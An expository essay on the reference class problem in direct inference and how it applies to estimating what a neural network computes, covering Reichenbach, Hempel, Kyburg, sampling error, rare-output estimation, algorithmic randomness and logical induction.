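# Choosing how specific an estimate should be when the most specific answer is to run the computation

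## Reference classes and the preference for the narrowest one

A reference class is a set of similar cases whose frequencies a reasoner uses to judge the case in hand. For example, an insurer pricing a policy for a forty-year-old smoker looks up how often forty-year-old smokers die within a year. Philosophers call this step, from a frequency in a class to a probability for one of its members, direct inference. Every case belongs to many classes, and their frequencies differ, so the reasoner has to choose which class to use. This is the reference class problem. The usual advice is to prefer the narrower class, a preference called specificity. This works well enough when information is scarce, but it becomes awkward when the case is a known computer program on a known input, because the reasoner can always learn more by running another step of the program, limited only by the time and computing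 power available.

In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn uses the example of a neighbour's dog called Flint. Someone who knows that 5% of dogs have fleas, and knows nothing else relevant, may infer a probability of 0.05 that Flint has them. But Flint is a dachshund. Suppose that only 2% of dachshunds have fleas (an invented figure). The two nested classes now give different probabilities, both based on true frequencies, and most people would choose 0.02.

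### Reichenbach's rule

The classic defence of choosing the narrowest class comes from Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who held that probability always means frequency in a class. A single event has no frequency, so he needed a way to apply a class's frequency to one of its members. In *Probability and Induction*, Reichenbach (1938) considers a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, whose doctor could use the death rate among men of forty or the death rate among tubercular people. Reichenbach answers, "We take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics," which here means tubercular men of forty. A cautious doctor will take an X-ray and narrow the class again. A reasoner may ignore a further division only if it leaves the frequency unchanged, as sorting patients by the first letter of their names would.

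Thorn restates the rule as two principles, in which freq(T|R) is the share of the members of R that also belong to T. By the first, someone who justifiably believes that freq(T|R) = u and that c is a member of R has a reason to assign probability u to c's being in T. This reason is defeasible, meaning that further knowledge can cancel it. By the second, a justified belief that c also belongs to a smaller class R′ inside R, with freq(T|R′) different from u, cancels the reason.

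Reichenbach argued that narrower reference classes are better because using them can win more bets. If an event B happens half the time in a class A, someone who always bets on B wins 50% of the bets. If A is then split into two halves, with B happening a quarter of the time in the first and three quarters of the time in the second, someone who bets against B in the first half and on B in the second wins 75%.

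Forecasts show the same gain when each is scored by its squared distance from the outcome, counting 1 if B happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 1/2 has an average score of 1/4, and one who says 1/4 in the first half and 3/4 in the second has 3/16, which is better. The difference, 1/16, equals the variance of the two frequencies around 1/2. As long as the forecaster knows the frequencies exactly, splitting a class never raises the average squared error, though in a particular case the narrower class can still give the worse forecast.

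The rule doesn't settle every case, because one class is narrower than another only if it falls entirely within it. Thorn supposes that 60% of small-breed dogs live to twelve, that 40% of boarhounds do, and that nobody has figures for dachshunds, which belong to both groups. Reichenbach advised making no judgement in such a case. Thorn thinks it reasonable to say at least that the chance of Flint, a dachshund, living to twelve is between 0.4 and 0.6.

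The choice of class also depends on what counts as "reliable". *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) describes a program that applies the rules of Henry Kyburg, a philosopher who followed Reichenbach but replaced single frequencies with intervals. Poor statistics produce a wide interval, and the program uses the narrower class unless its interval contains the interval of the broader class. Loui's example is a baseball game that the New York Mets will play at home, with Dwight Gooden pitching and Keith Hernandez batting. If nothing is known about games of exactly that kind, their interval for a Mets win is 0 to 100%, so the program uses the interval for home games in general, say 30 to 50%. If the narrow class gives 10 to 60% and home games give 40 to 80%, neither interval contains the other, so the program uses the narrow class even though its interval is wider.

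### Hempel's requirement

Carl Hempel arrived at a similar rule by asking when a statistic explains an event. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), he analyses explanations of this form: the probability of G among things of kind F is close to 1, and b is an F, so it was to be expected that b would be G. But two explanations of this form can both have true premises and favour opposite outcomes.

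Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, gives an example with assumed figures. In it, 90% of people infected with the malaria parasite fall ill, while 95% of people who carry one copy of the sickle-cell gene do not. A man called Jones is infected and carries the gene. The first figure would seem to explain his falling ill, and the second would seem to explain his staying well just as readily.

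Hempel's remedy is the requirement of maximal specificity. Let K be all the statements that people accept at the time. If K places b in a class F₁ that lies inside F, then K must also contain a law giving the probability of G in F₁, and that probability must equal r unless the law follows from the mathematics of probability alone. Suppose K includes the statement that 95% of infected carriers stay well. The explanation based on Jones's infection then fails the requirement, because the probability changes when his gene is taken into account. The explanation based on his gene meets it, because the probability is still 95% when the infection is included.

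The "unless" clause is needed because anyone who asks why Jones stayed well already knows that he did. K therefore implies that he belongs to the class of carriers who stayed well, in which the probability of staying well is 1. Without the clause, this true but useless statistic would defeat every explanation of anything that has already happened. Hempel excludes it because a theorem of mathematics cannot explain an empirical fact. In 1968 he also required that a class used in a statistical law neither be finite by definition nor contain a named individual as a matter of logic, which rules out a class defined as containing only Jones.

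His best example of when to narrow a class concerns radioactive decay. Radon has a half-life of 3.82 days, so after two half-lives a 10-milligram sample will very probably weigh between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams. Specifying the sample's temperature and pressure would put it in a much narrower class, but the theory of decay implies that they make no difference, so the explanation can leave them out. If someone weighed the sample an hour before the end and found 2.7 milligrams, however, a final weight between 2.4 and 2.6 would be very improbable, and no acceptable explanation of the result could ignore the weighing.

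Hempel came to see that his requirement and Reichenbach's rule serve different purposes. Reichenbach's rule is about how strongly to believe that b is G, given all the available evidence, while Hempel's requirement is about what can explain b's being G. The difference is clearest when we already know that b is G, because we can be certain of it and still lack an explanation. Neither rule takes the work of calculation into account, though Hempel remarked that working out a probability from everything in K would be "a hopelessly complex task". In practice, he said, people trim the evidence by judging much of it irrelevant.

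### Programs, and facts that nobody has worked out

Reichenbach explained that, on the classical picture of causality, narrowing the reference class moves the probability towards 0 or 1, until the class determines whether the event occurs. According to quantum mechanics, some probabilities stay between 0 and 1 however narrow the class. He thought this disagreement mattered little in practice, since people have to stop narrowing well before the limit anyway.

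With a trained neural network, estimators need not stop short of the narrowest reference class. The network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple fixed function applied between layers. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, which then stay fixed. One run of the network on one input is called a forward pass, and the operations it requires can be counted. A small network that reads an image of 784 pixels, passes it through 100 intermediate units and returns 10 scores needs 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 multiplications and about as many additions. A large model needs far more operations, but they can be counted just as exactly.

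A network's weights and input together determine its output before anyone runs the program. Some programs also draw random numbers, as a chatbot usually does when it picks its next word, but those numbers can be counted as part of the input. So someone who knows the network and the input but wonders what the output will be is uncertain because they haven't done the arithmetic, not because of chance or a missing measurement.

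This state of mind is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that logic or a known program already determines but the reasoner has not computed. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* uses the standard example, the googolth digit of pi, where a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. A probability of 0.5 that this digit is odd seems right, although the definition of pi already settles the matter. The 0.5 looks very much like a direct inference. Half of the ten digits are odd, odd and even digits appear about equally often in the parts of pi computed so far, and nobody knows of a narrower reference class that would change the probability, short of computing the digit itself.

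Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this 0.5, because it assumes logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one believes. Updating on evidence by Bayes's rule requires the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis, so the reasoner has to know what each hypothesis implies. An omniscient reasoner would give "the digit is odd" a probability of 1 or 0. A reasoner who answers 0.5 is giving a probability of 0.5 to a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. A joke on LessWrong illustrates the problem. If the false answer implies that I will win a billion dollars, and I give it a probability of one half, then a bet on the digit is worth at least half a billion dollars to me. Nobody reasons like that, but a theory of logical uncertainty has to explain why it is wrong.

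Hacking discusses a more practical complaint, which the statistician Leonard Savage had raised about the theory of personal probability. The theory treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can comply fully with it only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would lead to paradox.

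### Sampling and its error

Many questions about a network concern its behaviour over many inputs, and one forward pass does little to answer them. Even if each of the 784 pixels can only be black or white, there are about 10²³⁶ possible images, far too many to run. The usual method is sampling, also called the Monte Carlo method, which means drawing inputs at random, running the network on each, and averaging the results. Sampling is appealing in large part because it requires no understanding of what happens inside the network.

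Its error follows a simple law. Let the variance be the average squared distance between a single output and the true mean. After N independent runs, the expected squared error of the estimate is

variance / N.

The typical error is the square root of this, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Suppose a network flags 10% of incoming messages as spam, and each flag counts as 1 and everything else as 0. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With 100 runs, the typical error is 0.03, so an estimate of 7% or 13% would be unsurprising. With 400 runs the error is 0.015, and with 10,000 it is 0.003. Rare behaviour is even harder to estimate. If the network does something on one input in a million, 10,000 runs will include no instance of it about 99 times in 100, and the estimate will be zero.

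The same formula quantifies "reliable" in Reichenbach's rule. In his class A, B happens half the time, but in one half of A it happens only a quarter of the time. A forecaster who uses the figure for all of A to estimate the frequency in that half is off by 1/4, a squared error of 1/16. One who estimates it from n randomly drawn cases in the narrower class has an expected squared error of (3/16)/n. The two errors are equal at n = 3, so the wide class is better with two cases and the narrow one with four. In practice, the forecaster doesn't know the gap between the two frequencies in advance and so can't calculate this break-even point exactly.

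In Reichenbach's setting, the records limit how narrow the class can be, because they include only so many tubercular men of forty. For a network on a given input, the limit is the amount of computation allowed for the estimate. A reasoner can use that computation to sample other inputs. They can also run the first few layers on the input in question and then estimate what usually follows from the numbers found there, much as the person with the radon weighed the sample before the end. Each further layer narrows the class but requires more multiplications, so a reasoner with limited computation has to decide how narrow a class to use.

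## Why the narrowest class for a computation is the computation itself

Anyone who keeps narrowing a reference class ends up with a class that contains only the case itself. Take a small neural network that filters spam. It reads a message of 100 bits, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if it flags the message and 0 if it doesn't. Someone has a particular message and wants a probability that the filter will flag it. Reichenbach's rule then seems to lead to an odd conclusion:

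1. To judge a case, use the narrowest class with known statistics.
2. A deterministic program and one input form a class with a single member, in which the frequency of any output is 0 or 1.
3. Running the program reveals that frequency.
4. So the reasoner should always run the program.

If this argument is right, nobody should ever estimate what a program will do. A probability of 0.1 that the filter will flag the message would only mean that someone hadn't yet run the filter on it.

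Writers on direct inference met the same difficulty in examples about dogs and baseball games. Thorn points out that the frequency of anything in a singleton class, which has only one member, is 0 or 1. If the narrower class always wins, the class containing only the dachshund Flint overrides the statistics for dachshunds, and every other interesting direct inference fails in the same way. Loui describes the narrowest class for a Mets game as the games identical to that game. Either nobody knows the frequency of wins in this class, or somebody already knows who won and doesn't need a probability.

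### Known statistics and statistics for sale

*Objective Probability* (2013) turns premise 1 into a definition, under which the probability of a statement about an individual is the proportion in the smallest class with a known frequency. The word "known" matters because a singleton class lies inside every other class that contains its member. The frequency in the singleton class therefore fixes the probability, but only once the reasoner knows that frequency.

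*Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (Kyburg, 2013) sets out a rule for intervals, which Loui's program applies, and it gives the same result. Before anyone runs the filter, the frequency in the singleton class is 0 or 1, and nobody knows which. As Thorn explains, Kyburg's theory replaces this pair of values with the whole interval [0, 1]. Suppose that tests on past messages put the filter's rate between 8% and 12%. The interval [0.08, 0.12] lies inside [0, 1], so the reasoner uses the figures from past messages, even though the singleton class is narrower.

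*Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* (2013) mentions another way of handling overly specific classes, due to Fahiem Bacchus. If we know nothing about a narrow class, we may assume that its frequency matches that of the wider one. Taken literally, this fails for a class with one member, whose frequency can only be 0 or 1, not 10%. Thorn avoids the problem by using Bacchus's idea of expected frequency, the average of the possible frequencies weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of a flag is 0.1, the expected frequency in the one-member class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, the same as in the wider class.

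These treatments block the argument as it stands. Premise 1 is about statistics the reasoner knows, while premise 3 is about a statistic the reasoner could learn. The conclusion "always run the program" requires a further premise, that a reasoner should learn every statistic within reach. Reichenbach's betting argument supports this premise as long as learning takes no time or effort. His approach to missing statistics also supports it. When nobody has figures for the overlap of two classes, according to *Uncertain Inference*, the best the logician can do is recommend gathering more data.

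Often there is no more data to gather. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss an insurer who wants the probability that a woman called Alice will die within a year. No past customer is identical to Alice in every way. But anyone who has a program's weights can run it on the exact message in question and get the missing statistic with one forward pass. Kyburg summarizes his principles as using the most specific evidence at hand, taking account of background knowledge and not ignoring available data. These principles apply to evidence a reasoner already has, and don't determine whether more evidence is worth obtaining.

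It can also be unclear what information a reasoner has. Roth and Tolbert quote a puzzle about a rodeo that 1,000 people attended, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, as did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he paid is 0.9 based on the figures for scouts and 2/3 based on those for Canadians, and neither class contains the other. Roth and Tolbert say that there are no data for the narrowest class, since Alfred is its only member. But if the figures are exact counts, Alfred must have paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven people if the two groups of payers didn't overlap, but only ten people paid, and Alfred is the only person who could be in both groups.

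So the frequency in Alfred's singleton class was 1 and followed from the facts in the puzzle, much as a program's output follows from its weights and input. A logically omniscient reasoner can narrow the interval [0, 1] to a single point before anyone runs the program, so Kyburg's treatment no longer blocks the argument. The treatment works for programs only if "known" means "worked out". Kyburg assumes something close to this when he says statistics are of interest only if we can know some things about an individual without knowing everything.

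Half-finished calculations cause a further problem. In Thorn's example, 51% of the balls in all the urns made by one company are red, and a particular ball is in an urn of 100. An inspection shows only that exactly 49 of the 100 are white, so the share of red balls in this urn is between 0 and 0.51. That interval contains 0.51, so under Kyburg's rule the probability that the ball is red stays at 0.51. But 0.51 would be right only if all 51 of the other balls were certain to be red.

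Thorn proposes a different test, in which the reasoner compares what they know about the narrow class with what they would know about an arbitrary class of the same size drawn from the wider one. If they know something extra that bears on the outcome, they can no longer use the wider class's frequency. Before the filter runs, the reasoner knows no more about this message, the only member of the singleton class, than about any other, so they can still use the 10% figure. After the first layer, they may well know more, and the test can then rule out that figure, but it doesn't supply a replacement.

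### Coffa's objection

Hempel's account of explanation faced a similar problem. Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's Ambiguity*, supposes that most Texans are millionaires, that most philosophers are not, and that Jones is a Texan philosopher. Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity allows us to explain Jones's finances by referring to the class of Texan philosophers, as long as we know nothing else about him. But Jones may have been born while a Chinese mandarin was sneezing, and the frequency of millionaires may be different among Texan philosophers born at such moments. If so, anyone who learns about the sneeze can no longer explain Jones's finances by referring to Texan philosophers in general.

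Coffa considers the assumption that any class containing the case can be narrowed to one with a different frequency, even without using the trivial class defined by the outcome itself. If so, explanations keep failing as people learn more, and God would have no statistical explanations at all because he "knows too much". On this view, people can use Hempel's requirement only because they don't know most of the facts.

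The appeal to determinism and to frequencies of 0 and 1 comes from a reply to Coffa by the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, and Coffa's own objection uses neither. In *Comments on 'Hempel's Ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa* (1974), Salmon asks when a class is homogeneous for an outcome, meaning that no relevant way of dividing the class changes the outcome's frequency. A class is homogeneous if all of its members have the outcome or none do. According to a determinist, these are the only homogeneous classes, because in any other class some causal factor separates the members that have the outcome from those that don't. An omniscient being in a deterministic world would therefore deduce every event and have no use for statistics. Salmon thinks Hempel's account tacitly assumes such a world and reduces statistical explanations to imperfect deductions.

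Salmon himself rejects determinism. He says that no way of dividing the atoms in a radioactive sample picks out a group that decays at a different rate. A class can therefore be homogeneous even though only some of its members have the outcome, and genuinely statistical explanations may exist. But the spam filter is deterministic, even if atoms are not, because its weights determine exactly which messages it flags. Salmon reserves such exact knowledge of outcomes for God, but anyone who can run the filter can get it for a given message with one forward pass.

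### One output, an average and a rare event

Running the program is easy and usually sensible for a single message, but the argument is quite different when the question is about many messages. If the filter has 100 intermediate units and one output, a forward pass takes 100 × 100 + 100 = 10,100 multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second. Estimating the answer from other messages would take more computation. A sample of 400 messages takes 400 passes and gives only a probability of about 0.1, when one pass on the right message would have given the answer.

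In Reichenbach's medical example, records become scarcer as the class gets narrower. With a program, however, finding the exact frequency in a class takes one pass for each member, so a class with one member needs the least computation. Estimating a single output makes sense mainly when the reasoner lacks the time or compute for a full pass or doesn't have the message yet.

Someone who doesn't have the message yet is asking about an average, the share of 100-bit messages the filter would flag if all were equally likely. A reasoner could estimate this share from other spam filters, and the narrowest class would then contain only this filter. The frequency in that class need not be 0 or 1, since the share can be any multiple of 1/2¹⁰⁰ between them. But the filter's weights still determine it, and running the filter on all 2¹⁰⁰ messages would reveal it.

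Brute force would take 2¹⁰⁰ passes, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, which would last about 40 trillion years at a billion passes a second. It would also improve little on sampling. If the true share is 10%, a random sample of 10,000 messages estimates it with a typical error of 0.3 percentage points, and brute force would only remove that error.

Sampling fails too when the output is rare. Suppose another network with 100-bit inputs controls a valve and wrongly opens it on one input in 10²⁰. About 12.7 billion inputs would then open the valve, but at a billion random runs a second, finding the first one would take about 3,200 years on average. Until then the estimated probability is zero. That estimate has a squared error of only 10⁻⁴⁰, but it is useless to an engineer who needs to know whether the valve can open at all. Bringing the typical error down to a tenth of the true probability would take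 about 10²² runs.

If someone gave the engineer one of the 12.7 billion inputs that open the valve, a single pass would prove that it can open. To prove that it never opens just by running inputs, the engineer would need all 2¹⁰⁰ passes.

### Exact values that give no reason

Even with unlimited computing power, an exact answer could leave out the reason it is true. Consider a program that reads 100 bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. Brute force would show that it returns 1 on exactly 2⁹⁹ inputs, which is half of them. We can see this without running the program, because flipping the last bit of any input changes the answer, so the inputs form pairs in which one returns 1 and the other returns 0. Someone who ran the program on every input and kept only the total would have the right number, but wouldn't know whether it was a coincidence or whether a 101-bit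 version would also return 1 half the time.

For a single output, it is harder to say what a forward pass lacks as an explanation. The pass derives the output from the weights and the input by arithmetic, and a derivation from true premises meets most of Hempel's requirements for a deductive explanation. If we say that the pass doesn't explain the output, we have to accept that a correct derivation can fail to explain its conclusion.

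Coffa gives an example in which 1,000 kilograms of dynamite bring down a bridge a fraction of a second before an atomic bomb falling on it explodes. Whenever an atomic bomb explodes over a bridge, the bridge is in ruins a moment later. From this law and the bomb's explosion, we can deduce that the bridge is in ruins a moment after the explosion, but the explanation is wrong because the dynamite destroyed the bridge. We can't detect the mistake from frequencies, because the frequency of destruction among bridges under exploding atomic bombs is 1 with or without dynamite.

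Unlike the bomb, a forward pass includes the steps that produced the result, but it doesn't distinguish which of its 10,100 multiplications mattered. Perhaps five of the message's bits were enough to make the filter flag it, whatever the other 95 were. Someone who read the whole calculation could easily miss this, although it may be what they wanted to know.

### What a repair must supply

One possible repair is to limit which classes a reasoner may use, as Hempel did when he barred statistical laws about classes that logically must contain a named individual. But some troublesome classes have many members. Thorn's example is the class of Flint and all the dachshunds that die before twelve. Almost none of its members reach twelve, whatever Flint's health, and it is narrower than the class of dogs. A similar class for the filter would contain the message in question and every message the filter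 doesn't flag.

Kyburg and John Pollock exclude such classes by requiring "projectable" properties, roughly, properties fit for generalising from. Thorn complains that they give no criterion for which properties qualify. For programs, one could admit only classes whose members a reasoner can recognise with limited computation. But a limit on classes can exclude too much. A ban on singleton classes, for example, would stop the reasoner from using the result of a forward pass, even when the pass takes almost no computation and would give the answer.

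Another repair is to put a price on narrowing the class. Suppose that each unit of squared error costs a company £1. If the filter flags 10% of messages, a forecast of 0.1 for a single message has an expected squared error of 0.09. One forward pass removes all of that error, so it is worth buying at any price under 9p. For the average over all messages, a sample of 10,000 leaves an expected squared error of 0.000009, so the remaining passes are worth less than a thousandth of a penny in total. This partly answers Savage's complaint about the remote digit of pi, though working out what a pass is worth also takes computation. It doesn't produce a reason, because even if passes were free and the company ran them all, it might not discover that the inputs form pairs.

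Explanation therefore needs a standard other than accuracy and low effort. Exact computation has no error, but a slip of paper with the right answer written on it is just as accurate and takes almost no work to read. Coffa suggests that we explain an event by the most specific property that a law of nature connects with it. This rules out the mandarin's sneeze, since presumably no law of nature links it to Jones's finances. It helps much less with a network, because nearly every bit of the input can affect the score. The most specific relevant property of a message is then the full list of its 100 bits, which only that message has.

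## Reference classes that can be recognised in limited time

When Richard von Mises published the first axioms of probability in 1919, he had to decide which classes a reasoner may use. He based the axioms on the Kollektiv, an endless sequence of trials such as coin tosses. According to *Roots of Randomness*, a Kollektiv meets two conditions. The share of each outcome settles towards a limit as the sequence gets longer, and the limit is the same in every subsequence picked out by an admissible place selection. A place selection is a procedure for deciding whether to include each term without using that term's value. "Take every third toss" and "take each toss that comes after three heads" are place selections, but "take the heads" is not.

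A place selection defines a narrower reference class, so a Kollektiv is a sequence in which no admissible narrowing changes the frequency. If a coin's tosses form a Kollektiv, someone betting on them can't improve their odds by choosing when to bet. Salmon's homogeneous classes follow the same idea.

Von Mises didn't specify which place selections were admissible, and his definition fails if they all are. For any sequence of coin tosses, some list of places contains exactly the heads, and a procedure that follows this list selects only heads without looking at any toss. Abraham Wald showed in the 1930s that the definition works for any countable set of procedures, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* gives a proof. For random tosses, each procedure has probability zero of selecting an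 infinite subsequence with a different frequency, and countably many zeros add up to zero. In *On the Concept of a Random Sequence* (1940), the logician Alonzo Church suggested a natural set, the procedures that a computer program can carry out.

### A selection rule that computes pi

Church's choice suits coin tosses, but it disqualifies almost every sequence that a program can generate. Take the decimal digits of pi, and consider a rule that computes the nth digit from the definition of pi and selects place n if the digit is 7. The rule selects places such as 13, 29, 39 and 47. It is a proper place selection because it does not depend on the sequence it is applied to. In a sequence of rolls of a ten-sided die, 7s would be no more common at those places than elsewhere. In pi, every digit the rule selects is a 7, so the frequency of 7s rises from about a tenth to 1.

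This is the argument for always running the program, applied to an endless sequence. Applying the rule means doing the exact computation and then using the answer to define the class.

The obvious remedy is to limit how many steps the rule may take at each place. The limit has to be small compared with the number of steps in the computation it is meant to prevent. A program can find the nth digit of pi in a number of steps that grows only a little faster than n, so a rule allowed n² steps at place n can still pick out the 7s. But if the sequence consists of the 10th, 100th and 1,000th digits of pi and so on, a rule allowed n² steps at the nth term has only 10,000 steps for the hundredth term, which is the googolth digit. Nobody knows a way to compute that digit in anywhere near so few steps.

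With this limit, 7s should make up a tenth of any subsequence the rule can pick out. Nobody has proved this. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) points out that mathematicians haven't even proved that all ten digits are equally common in pi as a whole. If the conjecture is right, 0.1 is the best probability a reasoner with that much time can give, while a reasoner with enough time to compute the digit should say 0 or 1.

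### Coherence over what the reasoner has proved

Early proposals for reasoners with limited time dealt with consistency, not frequencies. The usual defence of the probability axioms is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But only a logically omniscient reasoner could avoid every Dutch book, because a bookmaker who knows the googolth digit of pi can make a certain profit from anyone who gives its true value a probability below 1.

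The probability axioms require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. In 1967, Hacking proposed a weaker standard that requires this only once the reasoner has proved the implication. In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, Haim Gaifman similarly required probabilities for arithmetic statements to be coherent only over what the reasoner has worked out.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues object in *Logical Induction* (2016) that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before someone finds the proof. Someone who has proved nothing about the googolth digit can give a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 that it is a 7 without breaking any rule.

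### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, another 2016 paper by an overlapping group (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues), turns the missing requirement into a test. It starts from Benford's law, which holds for many collections of numbers and gives the frequency of the leading digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d). About 30.1% of the numbers therefore begin with 1, and only 4.6% with 9. The powers of 3 provably follow the law. Of the first twenty, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, six begin with 1.

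The test uses powers of 3 that are far too large to write out. Let 3 ↑¹ k mean 3 to the power k, and let each further arrow repeat the operation before it:

3 ↑ⁿ 1 = 3, and 3 ↑ⁿ k = 3 ↑ⁿ⁻¹ (3 ↑ⁿ (k − 1)).

3 ↑¹ 3 is 27, 3 ↑² 3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3 ↑³ 3 is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The nth sentence in the Benford test is "The first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is a 1." It is false for n = 1 and n = 2, and probably nobody will ever know whether it is true for n = 3. But 3 ↑³ 3 is a power of 3, so someone who has to answer quickly should give the sentence a probability of log₁₀(2), about 0.301. A program passes the test if, within a set time limit, it gives these sentences probabilities that approach log₁₀(2) as n grows.

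A programmer could pass the Benford test by writing 0.301 into the program, but Garrabrant and colleagues want a general method that finds the right frequency itself. If a quick program could pick out values of n for which the first digit was usually 1, the reasoner should use the frequency in that narrower class instead of the overall frequency. They assume that no quick program can do this, and that the numbers 3 ↑ⁿ 3 follow Benford's law. Both assumptions seem likely, but neither has a proof. Other fast-growing sequences that follow the law would work just as well for the test.

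They call a set of sentences with no such exploitable subset an irreducible pattern. To define it exactly, they number all the sentences of ZFC, the standard formal theory of sets, and write φ_N for sentence number N. Let T(N) be the time a program may spend on N. The definition covers an infinite set S of these numbers for which ZFC proves or disproves every φ_N, and whose members some program can recognise within time T(N). Now take any program W as a selection rule, and let K(W) be its length in bits. Suppose W accepts at least m members of S within the time limit, where m is 3 or more, and let r be the share of the first m whose sentences are provable. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is one constant c such that, for every W and m,

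|r − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m.

With natural logarithms, √(log log m)/√m is about 0.12 for 100 sentences, 0.015 for 10,000 and 0.0016 for a million. The typical error of sampling also shrinks as 1/√m. The log log term is needed because the bound has to hold at every m, and a random sequence checked at every length will sometimes stray further than its typical error. K(W) loosens the bound for longer programs, since there are so many of them that a few will pick out a lopsided subset by luck. If a biased coin settled each sentence in S independently, S would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

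The powers of 3 show why small classes need this slack. Six of the first twenty powers begin with 1, and all six have odd exponents, so the frequency is 60% for odd exponents and zero for even ones. In the long run it is 30.1% for both. A reasoner who always used the narrowest class with a different frequency would split the powers into odd and even and do worse. The definition also places no condition on subsets with fewer than three members, so it excludes singleton classes. The class of all true sentences in S is infinite, but it would break the bound only if some program could recognise its members in time.

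### How the algorithm finds the frequency

To estimate φ_N, the algorithm considers the probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It also lists all the programs shorter than log N bits that accept the number N within the time limit. Each of these programs defines a reference class that contains φ_N. The algorithm uses them in pairs, in which X proposes a class and Y narrows it to the sentences that both programs accept. It then goes through the sentences in this narrower class in order, spending time T(N) trying to prove or disprove each, and stops at the first it can't settle. Suppose it has settled Q sentences and a share F of them were provable. The penalty for a candidate probability P is then the larger of

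K(X) and |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)).

For each P and Y, the algorithm finds the X with the lowest penalty. It scores P by the highest of these penalties over all Y, and returns the P with the lowest score. A good P therefore comes from a simple class that stays close to P however Y narrows it.

For example, suppose X is 20 bits long, Y is 10 bits long, and the frequency in the narrower class differs from P by 0.1. After 10,000 settled sentences, the second quantity is only 0.7, so the penalty is 20, the length of X. After 100 million, the second quantity is 59, and P looks like a poor estimate for that class.

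The proof that the algorithm works uses the program Z that recognises the irreducible pattern S. If P is close to the true frequency p, X = Z is a good choice against every Y, because S is irreducible and no narrowing moves the frequency far from p. The penalty stays below a fixed number, however large N becomes. If P is some fixed distance from p, the algorithm will eventually detect the error when Y = Z, because Z narrows any class X selects to a part of S, where the frequency is close to p rather than P. The penalty then grows with the number of settled sentences, unless X is so long that its length already counts heavily against it. The algorithm therefore returns a probability close to p for large enough N.

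Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as a search for a reference class that is simple and passes every quick test for randomness. For sentence number N, the algorithm tries up to N probabilities, N choices of Y, N choices of X and N earlier sentences, so sentence number 1,000 may need about a trillion program runs. Garrabrant and colleagues also did not try to make the probabilities satisfy the axioms as computing time grows. Outside irreducible patterns, nothing guarantees that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1.

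### Prices in a market for theorems

*Logical Induction* combines frequencies with consistency by weakening the Dutch book argument. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Every day the reasoner posts prices, and a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. Traders are programs that buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

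On any day, some sentences remain unproved, so a trader's shares could turn out to be worth different amounts. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the prover proves this sentence on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day has risked at most $50 by then, and afterwards gains 50 cents every day forever. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price at 50 cents. Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If a sentence costs 30 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader who buys both pays 80 cents and is certain to get a dollar back.

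"Logical Induction" proves that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. The algorithm lists all the efficiently computable traders, caps each one's losses, and combines them into a single trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. Each day it looks for prices at which this combined trader can make almost no profit. Such prices always exist because traders must respond to price changes gradually, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

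The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies uses place selections again. It concerns a sequence of sentences that a program can write down quickly, each of which is provable or disprovable. A selection rule here gives each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to infinity. The rule must be efficiently computable, but it can depend on market prices. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences tends to p under every such rule. For such a sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n also tends to p.

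The proof uses a trader's purchases as the selection rule. Suppose a tenth of the sentences are true, but the market keeps pricing some of them at 5 cents. A trader who buys whenever the price is that low has selected a subsequence, and because the sequence is pseudorandom, about a tenth of those shares pay a dollar. The trader therefore keeps making an average profit of 5 cents a share. To limit its losses, it waits for earlier purchases to settle before buying more. Since no efficient trader can exploit the market, the price can't keep dropping to 5 cents.

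One example uses the digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows even faster than towers of exponents. By the theorem, if no quick method predicts these digits, the price of "this digit is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.

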